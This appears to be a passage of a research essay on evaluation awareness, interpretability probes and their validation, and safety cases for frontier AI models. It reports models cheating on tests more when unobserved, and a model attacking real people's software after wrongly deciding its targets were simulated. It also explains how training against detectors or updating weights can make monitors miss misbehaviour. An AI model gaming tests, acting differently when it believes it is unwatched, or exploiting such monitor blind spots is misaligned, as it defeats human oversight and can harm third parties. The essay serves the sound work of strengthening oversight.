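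There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

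A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is artificial. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

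A developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse, or always somewhat better, in real use than in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion might be why it behaved well.

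An internal reading taken during a test solves only part of this problem. It can reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when the model doesn't say so, which helps a developer identify tests to distrust. Anthropic used internal readings this way in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its published account of the model's testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings linked that awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

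An outside critic, cheema, objects that Anthropic did not follow this up and that the card contains little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers who know that awareness affected 43% of transcripts cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's other results.

Readings meant to detect misbehaviour have a more basic limitation. If a model tells the truth because it suspects a test, there is no lie for a probe to detect. The negative reading is correct for that conversation, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. The exception is a model that keeps a bad goal in mind even while it behaves well, which is the coherent kind of misalignment that Anthropic thought its investigation would probably catch. A tendency that becomes active only when the model thinks it is unobserved might leave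 nothing to read during a test.

A more direct approach is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, then repeat the test and see what the model does. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations behind its argument both with and without this suppression. In Mythos Preview, suppression made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

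These results are mildly reassuring. Anthropic cites earlier research to support the method but says it has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose misalignment masked by the model's awareness of being tested. It also did not use suppression in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools. For those settings, it relied mainly on monitoring its staff's real use of the model, which avoids the problem of artificial tests but includes fewer extreme situations.

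### Signals to keep out of training

A detector's negative readings become weaker evidence each time developers use it to check whether they have trained away a fault it found, though developers will be tempted to use it this way.

Suppose a developer tries 20 fixes, none of which works, and checks each with an audit that misses the fault 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one fix passes. A developer who keeps the first fix that passes could easily end up with a faulty model and a clean audit, even though the detector's score was not used in training.

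Using the score as a training target is riskier, because the model's activations can shift so that the detector stops firing while the misbehaviour continues. The developer would not notice the rise in the miss rate, because they measured it on models that were not trained against the detector. For this reason, Grosse's sketch of a safety case keeps the features of concern out of the training objective.

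Anthropic compares its arrangement to the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets. It holds out its audits, and its monitoring during training and use, as the test set. When one of these exposes a fault, researchers build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use this as the validation set to compare possible fixes. The training data comes from a third source, different from both. Developing a fix for blackmail this way took several months.

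A signal can also enter training by accident, even when the developer has a policy against it. In February, Anthropic stated that it did not train models in ways that would directly reward reasoning for looking a particular way. In April, it disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the models' reasoning.

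Anthropic has a rule against training on such signals, and the only exceptions it reports concern written reasoning. It says it did not train Mythos Preview against any monitor that reads activations. Activation readings may therefore be better evidence than the written reasoning, although training on the reasoning could have affected the activations indirectly.

Even a held-out signal loses some of its independence each time a developer fixes the model in response to it. A developer could use one probe during development and reserve another for the final check before release. The reserved probe should differ from the first in training data and design, because two similar probes would tend to miss the same lies.

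### When a validation expires

A developer measures a probe's miss rate on one version of a model, and then the model changes. Companies often quantise models, storing the weights with less precision to save memory and computation. They also fine-tune them for new purposes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes trained before such updates still work afterwards.

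Duan trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of the models, making 2,520 comparisons.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
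|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of comparisons | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and Duan suggests that this usually leaves the relevant activations almost unchanged too. Fine-tuning doesn't have to preserve outputs. The drop in probe performance also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information, but in only 8% for unsafe requests and their safe lookalikes.

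A developer who rechecks only AUROC could miss a serious loss in detection. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

In most cases the signal was still present but had moved. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The toy probe from the first section shows how this can happen. It gave the lie at (1.5, 0.5) a score of 0.82 and the honest answer at (0.8, 1.4) a score of 0.31.

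Suppose fine-tuning swaps the two numbers. The same lie now produces (0.5, 1.5) and scores 0.18, while the honest answer produces (1.4, 0.8) and scores 0.73. With the threshold still at 0.7, the probe misses the lie and flags the honest answer, even though the activations distinguish the lie from the honest answer as well as before.

The repair is to swap the numbers back before applying the probe. Duan did the equivalent for real models by running the old and new versions on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This needs no labels. Of 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by Duan's lenient standard, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. Recoveries were often nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

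This is encouraging, but the probe still needs to be retested. Duan reports the repairs as AUROCs, so a developer would have to measure the miss rate at the threshold in use. None of the probes was designed to detect deception, and most of the tests used activations from the end of the prompt. A smaller check on the model's responses, which a lie detector has to read, found a larger average loss (0.082, compared with 0.030 for prompts). The map also restores only what both versions of the model represent. If fine-tuning gives a model a new way to deceive, aligning its activations with the old ones will not enable the probe to detect it.

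The number of alarms can fall because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. Suppose a monitor catches 73 of 100 bad steps in one month, and after an update it catches 40. The model may have taken only 55 bad steps while the monitor's catch rate stayed about the same, or it may have taken 100 again while the catch rate fell to 40%. To tell which happened, the developer needs to retest the monitor on known bad cases.

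Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any change to a model's weights, with spot checks after quantisation. The schedule below is based on this recommendation and on the other ways a validation can fail.

| What has changed | What to do before relying on a negative reading |
|---|---|
| Quantisation only | Run a stored set of known bad and harmless cases at the current threshold |
| Any fine-tuning, including small adapters | Measure the miss rate and false-positive rate again, try realigning the activations if they have worsened, then measure once more |
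| A new base model | Train new probes and repeat the full validation, including tests on model organisms |
| New tools, memory, system prompts or users | Test in the new setting, even though the weights are the same |
| The signal has guided training | Use a held-out signal for the release decision |
| No known change | Review a random sample of cleared traffic every month |

The fourth row matters because the model organism that Anthropic's audit missed had a fault that depended on reusing a memory file. A company could activate such a fault by adding a memory feature, without changing the model.

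Duan also trained a model to help developers with hundreds of monitors predict which ones an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. If a developer could check only 30% of the monitors, starting with those the model ranked most at risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods. Duan recommends using the model to decide what to check first, but warns that a low predicted risk cannot replace a measurement.

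### The place of internal readings in a safety case

Cooney and colleagues at AISI have proposed using a lie detector in a safety case to support one claim about a model's beliefs within a larger argument. They judged current detectors too weak for this role.

In its December account, AISI describes the usual safeguard as a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI considers this oversight essential because developers cannot yet guarantee how their models will behave. If these text monitors become less effective, as AISI expects, developers will need internal evidence more, but that evidence will not become more reliable as a result.

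In its April argument, Anthropic first estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. An internal reading taken before release would inform the first estimate, and a probe running during use would inform the second.

An audit that lowers the estimated chance that a model would attempt sabotage can also raise the estimated chance that an attempt would succeed. Suppose 2% of models like this one would attempt sabotage. Half of those are careless and never succeed, and the other half are skilled and succeed 20% of the time, so the overall risk is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. If an audit catches every careless model and no skilled one, the chance that a cleared model would attempt sabotage falls by about half, but the risk stays at about 0.2%. A developer who kept using the original average success rate of 10% would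 calculate a risk of about 0.1%, half the true risk.

Specialists in safety assurance would object to how developers present such arguments. Anthropic's reports partly follow the order Feakins and colleagues recommend, describing the model's uses and listing specific pathways to harm before assessing the risk. Lee and colleagues' complaint that standards of acceptability are unclear applies more directly. Anthropic gives no rates for grades such as "moderate", or for its view that an investigation would "likely" have caught a coherent bad goal, so a reader cannot calculate how much the risk would rise if the investigation had failed.

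Anthropic's exercises with deliberately faulty models are a start towards measuring the miss rate of an open-ended investigation, though Anthropic could reply that precise figures would be misleading until someone has measured it. In the exercises described in the two reports, the audits detected 15 of 19 faults, a miss rate of 21% with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. This total mixes easy cases with hard ones, most of the models were much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the audits relied heavily on behavioural tests. The miss rate for internal readings alone, on a current model with a fault that nobody planted, is still unknown.
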